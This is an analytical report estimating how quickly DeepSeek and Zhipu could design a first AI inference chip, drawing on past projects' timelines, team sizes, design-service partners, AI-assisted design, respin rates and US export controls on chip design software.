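The figures below cover only the eight projects in the first table. They exclude Biren because it was set up to make chips, and the phone processors because they are a different product. If only the year a project started is known, the count begins in the middle of that year.

On that basis, the longest each project can have taken to reach working samples is:

- Google, 15 months
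- Tencent, 16 months
- Baidu, 17 months from its public announcement
- Alibaba, 20 months
- Meta and OpenAI, about 24 months each
- Microsoft, 46 months
- ByteDance, at least four years

The median is 22 months, but the true figure may be a few months shorter because most of these times are upper limits.

The median time to volume use across the eight projects is at least three years. Google's chip was in use after 15 months and Alibaba's after 20, while Tencent's and Baidu's took about 36 and 37. Three of these four companies have not shown that they passed 10,000 chips. Of the other four, Microsoft's chip may never have been used much, Meta cancelled its roll-out, and ByteDance and OpenAI have not yet reached volume use. Averaging only the projects that reached volume use would make the wait look shorter, at a little over two years.

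| Outcome | Within 12 months | Within 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Tape-out | 2 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Working samples | 0 of 8 confirmed, possibly 1 | 5 or 6 of 8 |
| Volume delivery | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 confirmed, possibly 2 |
| Competitive volume delivery | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 confirmed, possibly 2 |

Google and Alibaba had the two tape-outs within 12 months. Google may also have had the one set of samples within 12 months, if its chips came back a few months before it deployed them. Meta's entry for samples within 24 months is uncertain because the month of its test is unknown. Google and Alibaba account for the possible successes in the last two rows. Neither published how many chips it had installed at that point, and "cost per token" was not a measure for the image and speech models of the time, so performance has to substitute for it.

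None out of eight does not mean no chance. A common correction for small samples, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record:

estimated chance = (successes + 1) ÷ (cases + 2)

This gives 10 percent (1 ÷ 10) for working samples within 12 months and 30 percent (3 ÷ 10) for tape-out in the same period.

### Biases in the record

Companies announce chips that work but keep quiet about those that don't. The public learned of Meta's cancelled roll-out only from unnamed sources, and other firms have probably abandoned projects that journalists never heard about. If there was one such failure for every two projects in the table, adding those four failures would lower the share with a tape-out within 12 months from 25 percent to 17 percent, and the share with samples within 24 months from roughly two-thirds to under half.

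Vague start dates cause larger errors. ByteDance's tape-out came about seven years after the team started, four after the hiring drive Reuters described, and two after the report of the Broadcom partnership. Baidu's figure of 17 months would be much higher if it included the company's work with FPGAs. Companies also like to count from a late date because it makes their engineers look fast.

Unveiling dates can mislead because a chip may be shown after it is already in wide use or before it is mass-produced. Alibaba was running clusters of tens of thousands of Zhenwu chips before it showed the chip to the public in January 2026, according to Geopolitechs' *Zhenwu AI chip and Alibaba's three-pillar AI stack*. The Standard's *Alibaba plans to spin off chip unit T-Head for separate Hong Kong listing* reports that the company unveiled the Zhenwu V900 in September 2026, with mass production planned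 for early 2027. T-Head's listing documents may settle some of these dates when they become public.

The choice of foundry matters most for DeepSeek and Zhipu. TSMC made at least four of the eight chips, and Samsung made Baidu's. None is known to have come from a foundry in mainland China. Mint's *China's AI race* reports that TSMC has suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers, so a Chinese newcomer can no longer count on the same access. The earlier timelines therefore show how long a first chip takes when manufacturing is not the main obstacle.

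Newcomers may benefit from AI tools that now write and check circuit descriptions, and they can buy more ready-made circuit blocks than Google could in 2013. But the chips have become harder to make. The two projects with the fastest tape-outs avoided high-bandwidth memory and used well-established manufacturing processes. It would be hard to run today's large language models on a chip without fast external memory, so DeepSeek probably cannot copy Google's shortcuts.

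### Where DeepSeek and Zhipu stand against the record

The 12-month column overstates Zhipu's chances, because the eight projects are timed from when they had a team or a design, and Zhipu had not reached that stage in July 2026. Its chance of having working samples by 7 July 2027 should therefore be well under the 10 percent that the rule of succession gives.

DeepSeek's position depends on which start date is right. If the project began in mid-2025, it was about 17 months old in December 2026. Five of the eight companies (Google, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and OpenAI) had taped out by that age. If DeepSeek has not, it belongs with Meta, Microsoft and ByteDance. At most one of those three, Meta, had taped out by month 24, which for DeepSeek falls in July 2027.

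If serious design work began only in July 2026, the estimate rests on the two in eight earlier attempts that taped out within 12 months. Either start date therefore gives DeepSeek an estimated chance of between a quarter and a third of taping out by the first deadline, before any reduction for unreported failures or for the foundry. Working samples by then are much less likely, because the tape-out would have to happen about five months earlier.

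The extra five months before the second deadline make a large difference. Counting from July 2026, DeepSeek would have 17 months until that deadline, 6 December 2027. Five of the eight companies taped out within 17 months, and three of them (Google, Tencent and Baidu) had working samples by then. All three had a foundry willing to make the chip.

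## Building a team and designing the chip

DeepSeek and Zhipu need people to design a chip before a foundry can make it. The table lists the specialists who design a large accelerator. The numbers are rough estimates for a first chip. They depend mainly on whether the developer does all the work itself or pays a design-service company to do some of it.

| Specialists | Main work | In-house design | With a design-service company |
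|---|---|---|---|
| Architects | Plan the chip and simulate its performance | 10–20 | 8–15 |
| Circuit designers | Write the circuit description | 40–60 | 10–15 |
| Verification engineers | Find faults before manufacture | 80–150 | 10–15 |
| Physical-design engineers | Place and wire the transistors | 40–60 | 2–5 |
| Packaging, test and board engineers | Turn bare chips into usable hardware | 15–30 | 3–5 |
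| Compiler and other software engineers | Make models run fast on the chip | 30–60 | 30–60 |

Excluding software, an in-house design takes roughly 190 to 320 people, and a design with a partner takes 35 to 55. The few public figures fall within these ranges. Alibaba's T-Head started with nearly 300 people. OpenAI had about 40 engineers on its chip in September 2025, according to TBPN Digest (2025), a news summary and so a weak source.

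The table may understate how many people verification needs. Verification engineers can outnumber designers by about five to one on processor projects, according to the industry website SemiWiki, but the table is based on a ratio of only about two to one.

About 16 months passed between OpenAI's first hires for its chip project and tape-out. OpenAI counts only nine of those months as design, which leaves about seven for recruitment and preparation. A team of 200 or 300 would probably take a year or more to recruit, because the senior engineers have to join first and choose the rest.

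China has many experienced chip engineers, including thousands who lost their jobs when OPPO closed Zeku. But Chinese law lets employers bar senior staff from joining a competitor for up to two years, which could prevent AI developers from hiring some of the best candidates at Huawei or T-Head. Buying a small chip company with a complete team would be faster than hiring one person at a time.

### In-house or with a partner

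A design-service company can take over a chip project at different points. Some customers provide only a specification, while others write the circuit description themselves and leave the layout, packaging and dealings with the foundry to the design-service company. The earlier a customer hands over the work, the fewer engineers it needs and the less control it has over the details of the chip.

A good partner mainly saves time. It already has verification and layout teams, knows the foundry's design rules, and owns circuit blocks that have worked in other chips. According to Tom's Hardware, Broadcom reuses much of its logic from one customer's design to the next, so it can deliver new chips faster than its competitors.

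In return, the partner takes a margin on every chip. Shan and colleagues describe Broadcom's margins as lower than Nvidia's but still high. The partner also keeps much of the know-how, so the customer may need the partner again for the next version. The partner's engineers may be working for the customer's rivals too, which creates a risk of leaks and means the customer has to compete for their time.

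VeriSilicon, a Shanghai company that designs chips for others and licenses its own circuit blocks, is an obvious Chinese candidate. It was one of the 15 companies that adapted their products to DeepSeek's UE8M0 format in 2025, according to the earlier Huxiu commentary, so its engineers already know part of what DeepSeek wants. However, it has no public record in large accelerators to match that of Broadcom, which helped Google develop its TPUs (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI, Broadcom debut custom Jalapeño chip for AI inference*).

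Hiring a partner is the only realistic way to get a chip within a year or so. A company that began building a full in-house team in July 2026 could still be recruiting in mid-2027. But finding a partner also takes time, normally three to six months, because the two companies have to agree on a specification, a price and who owns the design.

### What DeepSeek's hiring suggests

DeepSeek advertised 33 kinds of job in June 2026, none of them for chip designers. This is compatible with Reuters' report of private hiring if the company wants a small team and a partner. Recruiters can find 40 chip engineers by approaching them privately, but a team of 300 would be hard to hide. The advertised software jobs, which include compilers and communication software according to the Huxiu commentary, also fit this plan, since a developer has to do most of the software itself with or without a partner. But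 they are weak evidence that DeepSeek is developing a chip, because it needs the same skills to run its models on Huawei's hardware.

The hiring may have begun well before Reuters' story. The Taiwanese trade newspaper DigiTimes reported that DeepSeek had started a "major recruitment drive" for semiconductor experts, according to Wccftech's *DeepSeek Is Reportedly Exploring To Develop In-House AI Chips*. Huxiu dates the first press reports of such a search to February 2025. If those reports were right, DeepSeek was still talking to design firms 17 months later. Either recruitment went slowly or the first hires spent that time studying the options.

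### DeepSeek's head start

DeepSeek has already published much of what a chip designer would want to know from a customer. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), which the company presented at ISCA, describes what held the V3 model back on Nvidia's H800 chips. For example, the H800 lost about a sixth of its computing power because 20 of its 132 processing units were busy moving data instead of calculating.

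The network between chips also limits how fast V3 can answer. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that it contains many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. The experts sit on different chips. In every layer of the model, the system therefore has to send each token to nine experts and collect the results. Zhao and colleagues assume that each chip handles 32 tokens at a time and that each token consists of about 7,000 numbers. Each number takes one byte on the way out and two on the way back. Over a link that carries 50 gigabytes a second, the transfers in one layer take:

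3 bytes × 32 tokens × 9 experts × 7,000 numbers ÷ 50 GB per second ≈ 121 microseconds

The system alternates between two batches, which doubles the time per layer, and V3 has 61 layers. A token therefore takes at least 14.8 milliseconds, which limits a user to about 67 tokens a second. With the 900-gigabyte-per-second links in Nvidia's GB200 racks, the limit would be about 1,200. Both limits are theoretical, but they show why a fast processor with slow links would serve DeepSeek poorly.

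Memory is another constraint. A model stores intermediate results for every token in a conversation in its KV cache. DeepSeek's V3 needs about 70 kilobytes per token, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needs 516. For an input of 98,000 tokens, the average DeepSeek reported in December 2026, V3 would need about 7 gigabytes and Llama about 51. A chip for DeepSeek's models can therefore serve more users than a chip for Llama with the same memory.

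Zhao and colleagues ask chipmakers for more accurate low-precision arithmetic, faster communication, and closer integration of the networks within and between servers. According to Huxiu, they also want chips to convert numbers between formats in hardware and to handle communication in a separate unit.

DeepSeek turned its preference for UE8M0, a format for scale factors, into a product requirement. Models often store numbers in eight bits or fewer, with groups of numbers sharing a scale factor that restores their true size. UE8M0 uses all eight of its bits for an exponent, so the factor is always a power of two. To multiply by 8, for example, the chip only has to add 3 to an exponent, which takes much less circuitry than ordinary multiplication. An open industry standard from 2023 includes essentially the same format, and Jalapeño's number formats come from that standard.

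DeepSeek has also released DeepGEMM, a library for matrix multiplication, the calculation that takes up most of a model's computing time. DeepSeek wrote it for Nvidia's chips, so a new chip would need its own version, although Huxiu's commentator thinks chip designers can run it straight away. Engineers can instead use the library as an exact description of the calculations to check a new chip's results and speed.

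All this mostly shortens the specification and architecture stage, where DeepSeek could probably save two or three months. DeepSeek can also start on the software early and give verification engineers real data from its models. But the chip still needs a circuit description, verification and a layout, which together take a year or more. Some of DeepSeek's requests, such as very fast links between chips, would make those stages harder because few companies can design them.

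The specification also goes out of date. V3 used 8-bit arithmetic, and V4, released 16 months later, moved to 4-bit. Huxiu reports that on inputs of a million tokens, V4 needs 27 percent as much calculation and 10 percent as much KV-cache memory as its predecessor. A chip designed around V3 would have the wrong balance of arithmetic and memory for V4, and the models may change again before DeepSeek's chip is ready.

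### How fast was Jalapeño?

OpenAI's Jalapeño is the best evidence that a model developer can design a competitive first chip quickly. It is an ambitious design, with 216 gigabytes of the latest high-bandwidth memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026), and a main die about as large as a factory can print. OpenAI says it took nine months to go from initial design to tape-out. That is impressive for such a chip, but it covers only part of the project.

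| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| By April 2024 | OpenAI and Broadcom are working together |
| Mid-2024 | OpenAI starts hiring the team |
| About February 2025 | The nine months of design begin |
| November 2025 | Tape-out |
| About May 2026 | The first chips come back |
| June 2026 | OpenAI announces that samples are running a model |
| August 2026 | A second version is in the factory |
| End of 2026 | OpenAI's target for first deployment |
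| During 2027 | Production grows, mostly towards the end of the year |

The first date comes from Tom's Hardware, which reported in October 2025 that the two companies had worked together for more than 18 months. They had therefore worked together for at least 19 months before the tape-out, and the nine months were only the second half of that work. The nine months probably exclude early architecture studies and recruitment, although OpenAI has not defined "initial design". The main text of OpenAI's June announcement makes clear that the period ended at tape-out, although the summary confusingly states that the chip went "from design to production" in nine months.

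The next stage took longer than the usual five months. Shan and colleagues wrote in late August that OpenAI had been testing real chips for only three months, so the first ones must have arrived around May, six months after tape-out. Samples were running a model by 24 June, in the seventh or eighth month. If a Chinese developer needed seven months from tape-out to working samples, it would have to tape out by early December 2026 to have them by 7 July 2027, or by early May 2027 to have them by 6 December.

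Deployment takes longer still. On 25 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* that it was still qualifying the chip for production. Qualification means checking that a chip lasts under heavy use and that the factory can make it consistently. OpenAI planned to begin deployment by the end of the year but had not announced a start as of early December.

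### What a Chinese developer lacks

DeepSeek has some of the advantages that helped OpenAI. It knows its own models in detail, can use them for design work, and has engineers who write very fast low-level software. According to Huxiu, DeepSeek also raised 51 billion yuan (about $7 billion) in June 2026, planned to spend 60 to 70 percent of it on computing infrastructure, and listed its own AI chip among the projects.

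Whether that is plenty depends on which cost estimate is right. Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) estimate in *Design Conductor 2.0* that taking a chip to tape-out costs more than $400 million and takes hundreds of people 18 to 36 months. They work for Verkor, which builds AI agents for chip design, so they have an interest in making the usual method look expensive. But Calcalist's *DeepSeek moves beyond AI models with custom chip project* puts the cost of a competitive AI chip even higher, at billions of dollars. DeepSeek could comfortably afford the lower figure. Even $400 million is about four times Zhipu's 2025 revenue, so Zhipu would need to raise money.

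Most importantly, both developers lack a partner like Broadcom. ByteDance was working with Broadcom in 2024, so such a partnership was once possible for a Chinese company. US controls on advanced chips now make it much harder, and a Chinese partner would probably have fewer proven design blocks to reuse. OpenAI also had an experienced leader in Richard Ho, who had worked on Google's TPUs. Neither Chinese company has named anyone comparable, though DeepSeek may have hired someone in secret. OpenAI could also use TSMC's 3 nm process and the newest memory, but a Chinese developer can't count on either.

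With these handicaps, DeepSeek is unlikely to match OpenAI's nine months. Tom's Hardware puts the normal time to design a custom chip from scratch at 18 to 24 months. DeepSeek's preparation and AI tools should help, so a reasonable estimate is 12 to 18 months from choosing a partner to tape-out. If DeepSeek chose a partner in October 2026, tape-out would fall between October 2027 and April 2028. It might then just meet the second deadline for tape-out, but it would miss the one for working samples. To have samples by 6 December 2027, it would need either to have started detailed design by mid-2026 or to work nearly as fast as OpenAI.

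### How much AI speeds up the design

OpenAI's engineers used AI to try more versions of the circuits and to shorten each round of design, measurement and verification. According to Shan and colleagues, OpenAI says AI reduced the area of the matrix-multiplication circuits by 10 percent and that of another group of arithmetic circuits by 8 percent. OpenAI has not said how many months AI saved, but All About Circuits reports that its president, Greg Brockman, told CNBC the effect on the timeline "was very surprising to us". Some of the speed must have come from Broadcom's reuse of proven logic.

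Researchers have gone further on smaller chips, letting AI do nearly all the design. *QiMeng* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the Chinese Academy of Sciences that designed the logic of a simple processor in five hours. The processor performed about as well as Intel's 486, which dates from 1989. A second version was comparable to Arm's Cortex-A53, a phone processor core from 2012. The team was still in the first of three planned phases and had not yet joined QiMeng's parts into one system.

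Verkor's agent, Design Conductor, also handles layout. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) gave it a 219-word requirements document, and it produced the complete layout of a small processor in 12 hours. Five months later, a second version of the agent, using newer AI models, spent 80 hours designing VerTQ, a circuit that handles a language model's attention calculations and compresses its KV cache.

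| Design | Size | AI's part in the work | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First QiMeng processor | 4 million logic gates | Logic design | 5 hours |
| Verkor's processor | 0.005 mm² | Written requirements to layout | 12 hours |
| VerTQ | About 6 mm², estimated for a 16 nm process | Idea to a layout for a reconfigurable chip | 80 hours |
| Jalapeño | About 800 mm² | Help with parts of the design | 9 months for the whole design |

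VerTQ would take up less than 1 percent of the area of a chip like Jalapeño, and it lacks much of what a real product needs, such as error handling, which Krishna and colleagues told the agent to leave out. Because they had few simulation servers, the agent could test the circuit with a complete language model only on texts of up to 64 tokens, whereas DeepSeek's users send texts of tens of thousands of tokens. They also found the main bottleneck was the time people needed to review the agent's work.

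The rate of progress is more impressive than the circuit. Krishna and colleagues estimate that the second version of their agent could handle tasks 80 times as large as the first. If agents keep improving at anything like that rate, a team that starts in 2027 could write and debug its circuits much faster than OpenAI did in 2025. This is a good reason not to rely only on the record of earlier projects. But AI can't do much to shorten the months in the factory, and a small team still has to check what the agents produce.

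Ordinary chip teams have not yet seen such gains. Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification* reports that 83 percent of participants in a 2026 industry survey were using AI for verification beyond the trial stage, but only 9 percent had integrated it broadly into their work. Participants used it most to find the causes of faults and write tests.

The gains in software are clearer. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to get three openly downloadable models, including one of its own, running fast on Jalapeño within two months, although they were not part of its original production plan for the chip. OpenAI reports that for selected parts of one model, the AI-written routines ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those human experts had written. DeepSeek could use its own models the same way to shorten the time between receiving its first chips and running a model on them.

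### Verification and respins

Most chips need at least one respin, in which the design is corrected and manufactured again. Siemens, which sells design software, regularly surveys chip engineers with Wilson Research Group. In 2026, only 5 percent of participants working on custom chips and other integrated circuits said the first version of their chip was good enough for production, down from 14.4 percent in 2024, according to Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026).

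These numbers are less precise than they look. Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) surveyed 320 people working on such chips, so 5 percent is only about 16 people. Flaherty's *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success* reports higher success rates of 32 percent in 2020 and 24 percent in 2022. But Siemens began recruiting participants differently in 2024, according to Verification Academy's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution*, and that change may explain part of the fall since 2022. Delays are also common, with three-quarters of projects behind schedule in 2024 and most behind in 2026.

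A chip can fail even when every part has passed its own tests. Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* attributes many of the hardest faults to interactions between parts, which engineers may discover only when they run real software on the finished chip. For example, the arithmetic units and the memory interface may each work on their own, but if both draw full power at once, the voltage may drop and corrupt the results.

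Newcomers seem to do worse than established chip companies. In Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*, Harry Foster, who runs the survey, argues that software companies put too little effort into verification because they are used to releasing products quickly and fixing them later. He recommends devoting 60 to 70 percent of engineering effort to it. Siemens sells verification tools and gives no separate success rate for newcomers, so his argument is more an informed opinion than a finding. It is still a fair warning for DeepSeek and Zhipu, whose engineers come from software.

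A chip can have faults that rule out mass production and still run a language model, perhaps slowly or with some of its circuits switched off, so the 5 percent is not the chance of working samples. Jalapeño's first version ran several models well, but OpenAI still sent a second version to the factory, with about 25 percent better performance per watt. If DeepSeek taped out with an experienced partner, its first chips might have around a three in four chance of running one of its models within a few months.

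Respins matter much more for volume delivery. If a fault affects only the wiring, the foundry can often reuse the masks for the transistors, so the delay is closer to four months than eight. A fault in the transistors requires a complete new set of masks. A developer that taped out in February 2027 and had samples in July would get corrected chips between November 2027 and March 2028. It would be very unlikely to have 10,000 chips serving users by 6 December 2027 unless it ordered the first version in quantity and accepted its faults.

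## Access to design software and licensed circuit blocks

Engineers can't place billions of transistors by hand, so they rely on design software from the first line of the circuit description to tape-out. Chip companies usually license this software for one to three years at a time. They also license some circuits as ready-made blocks. The leading software and many of the best blocks come from American companies, so US export rules largely determine who in China can lawfully use them.

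### What the software does

A simulator tests the circuit description against the specification. A synthesis program then converts the description into logic gates, the small circuits that perform operations such as AND and OR. A place-and-route program positions and wires the gates. Other programs check the timing, the power supply and whether the foundry can print the layout.

Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA dominate the market for chip design software. Together they hold more than 70 percent of the Chinese market, according to MLex's *US lifts China export curbs on Synopsys, Siemens, Cadence software* (2025). Synopsys and Cadence are American. Siemens is German, but it bought its design-software business from an American company, Mentor Graphics.

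Customers rarely switch design software, because an error in a checking program can ruin an expensive set of masks. Engineers prefer programs already used to design many working chips. Foundries strengthen this preference by testing the big suppliers' programs on each new process before customers use it. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design* (2026), Cadence and Synopsys had certified complete sets of tools for TSMC's forthcoming A14 process on an Arm processor core by November 2026, with Siemens to follow. A new supplier has neither the track record nor the same early access to the foundry's data.

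AI has not made chip designers less dependent on the three companies' software. Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (2026) explains that new AI agents propose changes to a design, but established programs still check the results. DeepSeek could use its own models to write circuit descriptions faster, but it would still need trusted software to check them.

### The foundry's design kit

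A process design kit (PDK) is a set of files in which a foundry describes one manufacturing process, including models of how the transistors behave and rules for the width and spacing of the wires. The design software reads the kit, so a layout made with one foundry's kit can't be used at another foundry. Processes differ greatly even within one foundry. TSMC's N3P, a 3 nm process, has 2.3 times as many design rules as its 5 nm generation, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC gives a sneap peak at AI Design Kit* (2026).

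A developer that changes foundry can keep its circuit description. Its engineers have to run synthesis again with the new foundry's library of gates, then redo the placement, wiring and checks. The developer also needs new versions of some licensed blocks, which may not exist for the new process. Changing foundry requires little rework during the architecture stage, but just before tape-out it could mean repeating most of the six to nine months of layout work.

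ByteDance may have had to redo layout work when it turned from TSMC to Samsung. If so, that would explain part of its delay.

### US restrictions since 2022

The first control aimed specifically at chip design software took effect in October 2022. *Implementation of Certain 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions on Four Section 1758 Technologies* (2022), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, restricted exports of software specially designed for gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate that switches the current surrounds the channel. Foundries need these transistors for the most advanced processes, at roughly 3 nm and below. The control would affect a chip made on Samsung's 3 nm or 2 nm process, but not 7 nm or 5 nm designs, or chips made on TSMC's 3 nm process, which uses an older type of transistor.

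Design programs usually run only with a software key, a code that the supplier renews when the customer extends its licence. In December 2024 the bureau's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) closed a loophole by putting these keys, including renewals, under the same controls as the software they unlock. Each new key therefore counts as a new export, as WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions on Semiconductors and Advanced Computing* (2024) explains. A Chinese company that bought its software legally can lose access to it at the next renewal if the rules have changed in the meantime.

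The same package added controls on software for advanced packaging, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS’s December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*. These controls could affect the tools engineers use to connect a processor to high-bandwidth memory.

The broadest restriction came in May 2025 and lasted less than six weeks. The bureau sent letters to the three suppliers requiring a licence for ordinary design software if any party to the sale was in China (Kirkland & Ellis, 2025), whether or not the customer was on the Entity List. Cadence's letter was dated 23 May (Export Compliance Daily, 2025), and Synopsys received its letter on 29 May. The bureau withdrew the restrictions with immediate effect on 2 July, according to Synopsys (2025).

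Washington imposed the restrictions on chip design software in response to China's limits on rare-earth exports and lifted them as part of a trade deal, according to Hawkins's *US lifts chip design software curbs on China in trade deal*. They could therefore return quickly if the two governments fall out again. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026).

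The Affiliates Rule, which is also suspended, could return on the same date. It would extend Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Zhipu could not then avoid its restrictions by setting up a chip subsidiary, and developers would have to check who owns their design partners.

The bureau issued further controls in November 2026, but they deal mainly with data centres, chip exports and foundries. They did not restore the general restriction on selling design software to China.

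### What DeepSeek and Zhipu can lawfully license

DeepSeek was not on the Entity List in October, so its access to design software depends on where its chip will be made. Under Bureau of Industry and Security regulations, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a customer will use its software to design an "advanced-node" chip for production in China. For processors, "advanced-node" generally means a process of 16 or 14 nm or below, so the rule covers SMIC's 7 nm process. The July 2025 reversal withdrew the May letters but left this rule in place.

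The table shows when a supplier needs a US licence to provide ordinary American design software. It does not cover permission to manufacture the chip.

| Developer | Advanced chip made abroad | Advanced chip made in China | Older-process chip made in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | No, except for gate-all-around software | Yes | No |
| Zhipu | Yes | Yes | Yes |

DeepSeek's legal advantage over Zhipu largely disappears if both companies use SMIC's 7 nm process. DeepSeek may have trouble getting custom engineering help even for a chip made abroad, because US controls on powerful AI chips also cover related software and technology.

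Hiring a design-service company doesn't remove these restrictions. The rule on advanced chips made in China depends on what the software is used for, so it still applies if VeriSilicon or another partner does the design. For a Zhipu chip made on an older process, a partner might lawfully use its own American software, but it could not give Zhipu controlled American technology without a licence. Suppliers have reason to be careful about such arrangements, because in July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university that was on the Entity List and had bought through front companies.

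A partner outside China would not help much either. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the bureau now interprets its rule on advanced AI hardware as covering exports that a Chinese-headquartered company buys directly or indirectly. A Taiwanese design company could not avoid the rule by placing DeepSeek's order in its own name.

These restrictions have not stopped listed companies from designing chips. Huawei, Cambricon and Moore Threads have all released new processors since they were listed. They may have used Chinese programs, software they already owned, or unauthorised copies. Zhipu is in a weaker position because it had never designed a chip before it was listed, so it probably has no older design software to use.

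### How complete the Chinese tools are

Chinese suppliers cover almost every step of chip design, but not equally well. The leading company, Empyrean, started out making software for analogue circuits and display panels. Primarius specialises in modelling individual transistors and simulating small circuits very precisely. But an AI accelerator consists mostly of digital logic, for which the most important programs are those for large-scale verification and layout. The assessments in the table are rough judgements.

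| Step | Chinese suppliers | Readiness for a large 7 nm or 5 nm chip |
|---|---|---|
| Simulating the circuit description | UniVista, X-Epic | Usable, but less proven on very large designs |
| Synthesis | Empyrean and smaller firms | Weak |
| Placement and wiring | Empyrean and smaller firms | Weakest step, especially at 5 nm |
| Timing and layout checks | Empyrean | Some tools support 5 nm, but the foundry must approve them |
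| Transistor models and circuit simulation | Primarius, Empyrean | Strong, including at 5 nm |
| Package analysis | Xpeedic | Usable |

The process node matters little for the first step because the circuit description doesn't depend on the factory. A team without American simulators could therefore start verification with Chinese ones. The team might need more computers and time, but it wouldn't have to wait for a foundry to approve the software.

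Empyrean's recent acquisitions confirm where the gaps are. They are meant to strengthen verification, placement and routing, and logic optimisation (Li, 2026, *Empyrean's EDA acquisitions could give Korean chip designers cheaper tools*). Empyrean plans to pay about $33 million for a controlling stake in Easy-Logic, a specialist in logic optimisation (Li, 2026, *China's Empyrean Tech targets digital EDA gaps with US$32.9 million Easy-Logic acquisition*). A purchase announced in November 2026 is unlikely to produce well-tested tools in time for a 2027 tape-out.

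Empyrean has also launched AI agents, but its published results for digital design are modest. In a test on an open-source processor, its agent raised the top speed by about 1 percent, from 1.81 to 1.83 GHz, by improving the library of gates, according to 聯合新聞網's *讓晶片設計24小時不間斷 陸國產EDA巨頭華大九天殺進Agent賽道* (2026). This does not show that the software can lay out a whole accelerator.

Huawei has gone furthest in combining Chinese design programs. In 2023 it said that it and its partners had developed tools for processes of 14 nm and above. TechNode's *Huawei connects Chinese chip-design tools in real-world project* (November 2026) reported that Huawei had linked several Chinese developers' software into a working toolchain and tested it on an actual chip project. This is the best evidence so far that a fully Chinese set of tools can work. But Huawei has thousands of chip engineers who can fix problems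 between programs, and neither DeepSeek nor Zhipu can match that.

Qiyunfang, a company linked to Huawei, said in October 2025 that more than 20,000 engineers were using its tools, but nobody has independently verified the figure, according to Xataka's *El último eslabón que le faltaba a Huawei para prescindir de Occidente*. Even if accurate, the figure would not show what the engineers were designing. No company has publicly demonstrated a large 7 nm or 5 nm accelerator designed entirely with Chinese software.

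### Licensed circuit blocks

A large inference chip usually needs three kinds of specialised connection. A memory interface links the processor to its high-bandwidth memory. If the designers split the processor into several pieces of silicon, chip-to-chip links join them inside one package. High-speed input and output circuits connect the accelerator to other accelerators and the rest of the server.

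Each of these blocks has two main parts. The controller is ordinary digital logic, which engineers can move to another process fairly easily. The physical interface sends and receives the electrical signals, and its designers have to adapt it to each process. They usually make a test chip to prove that it works, so developing a new version can take a year or more.

American suppliers offer many licensed circuit blocks for the leading foundries outside China. Synopsys is preparing blocks for Intel's 14A process, including links that run at 224 gigabits a second and the latest version of PCIe, the standard connection inside servers, according to Verdict's *Synopsys certifies AI-powered EDA flows for Intel 14A process* (2026). Synopsys (2026) also advertises blocks that have already worked in chips made with TSMC's advanced processes. A developer using SMIC's 7 nm process can't count on a similar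 range from American suppliers.

Link speed matters especially to DeepSeek, whose models send a lot of data between chips. To match the 900 gigabytes a second in Nvidia's GB200 racks, a chip would need at least this many lanes in each direction:

900 gigabytes × 8 bits ÷ 224 gigabits per lane ≈ 32 lanes

At 112 gigabits a second per lane, it would need about 64 lanes, and at 56 gigabits, about 129. More lanes take up more space at the edge of the chip and use more power. DeepSeek could accept a slower connection, but that would give up some of the benefit of designing a chip around its own models.

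Chinese suppliers can fill some of the gaps. UniVista and Innosilicon offer interfaces for high-bandwidth memory and for links between chips, and VeriSilicon licenses many other blocks. PCIe blocks a generation or two behind the newest are also fairly easy to find. The fastest links between accelerators are the hardest to replace, because few companies anywhere can design them. A block listed in a catalogue may exist only as a design, so a buyer should ask whether it has worked in a chip manufactured on the process the buyer plans to use.

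### The likely delay

Using only Chinese tools from the start would probably delay tape-out by about six to ten months. This estimate assumes that layout would take 50% longer and verification 20% longer. Layout normally takes six to nine months, so the slowdown would add three to four and a half. Verification normally takes nine to fifteen months, so it would add two to three. Setting up the tools and training engineers might add another one to three months. The total would be a little lower if some of this work overlapped, and higher at 5 nm.

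A cut in supply halfway through a project could matter much less or slightly more, depending on when the software keys expire. The estimates below are for a 7 nm chip.

| Situation | Likely delay to tape-out |
|---|---|
| Existing American licences continue | 0–1 month |
| Supply stops for a few weeks, as in 2025 | 0–2 months |
| Supply stops for good, but the keys last until tape-out | 1–3 months |
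| Supply stops for good and the keys expire during layout | 6–12 months |
| The team uses only Chinese tools from the start | 6–10 months |
| A physical interface does not exist for the chosen process | About 12 months, unless a slower substitute will do |

With a Chinese partner that has already taped out 7 nm chips, the delay from using Chinese tools could fall to perhaps three months, because the partner would have a set of programs that work together.

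Design software is therefore unlikely to determine when DeepSeek tapes out. The chance that software or circuit blocks cause the longest delay is perhaps 15 percent, and a missing high-speed interface is a more likely cause than missing software. The choice of foundry matters more, because it determines which tools DeepSeek may lawfully use and which blocks are available. For Zhipu, the tools could easily add half a year, but it started so late that it would probably miss both deadlines even with full access to American software.

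## Finding a factory: foreign foundries, SMIC and the queue

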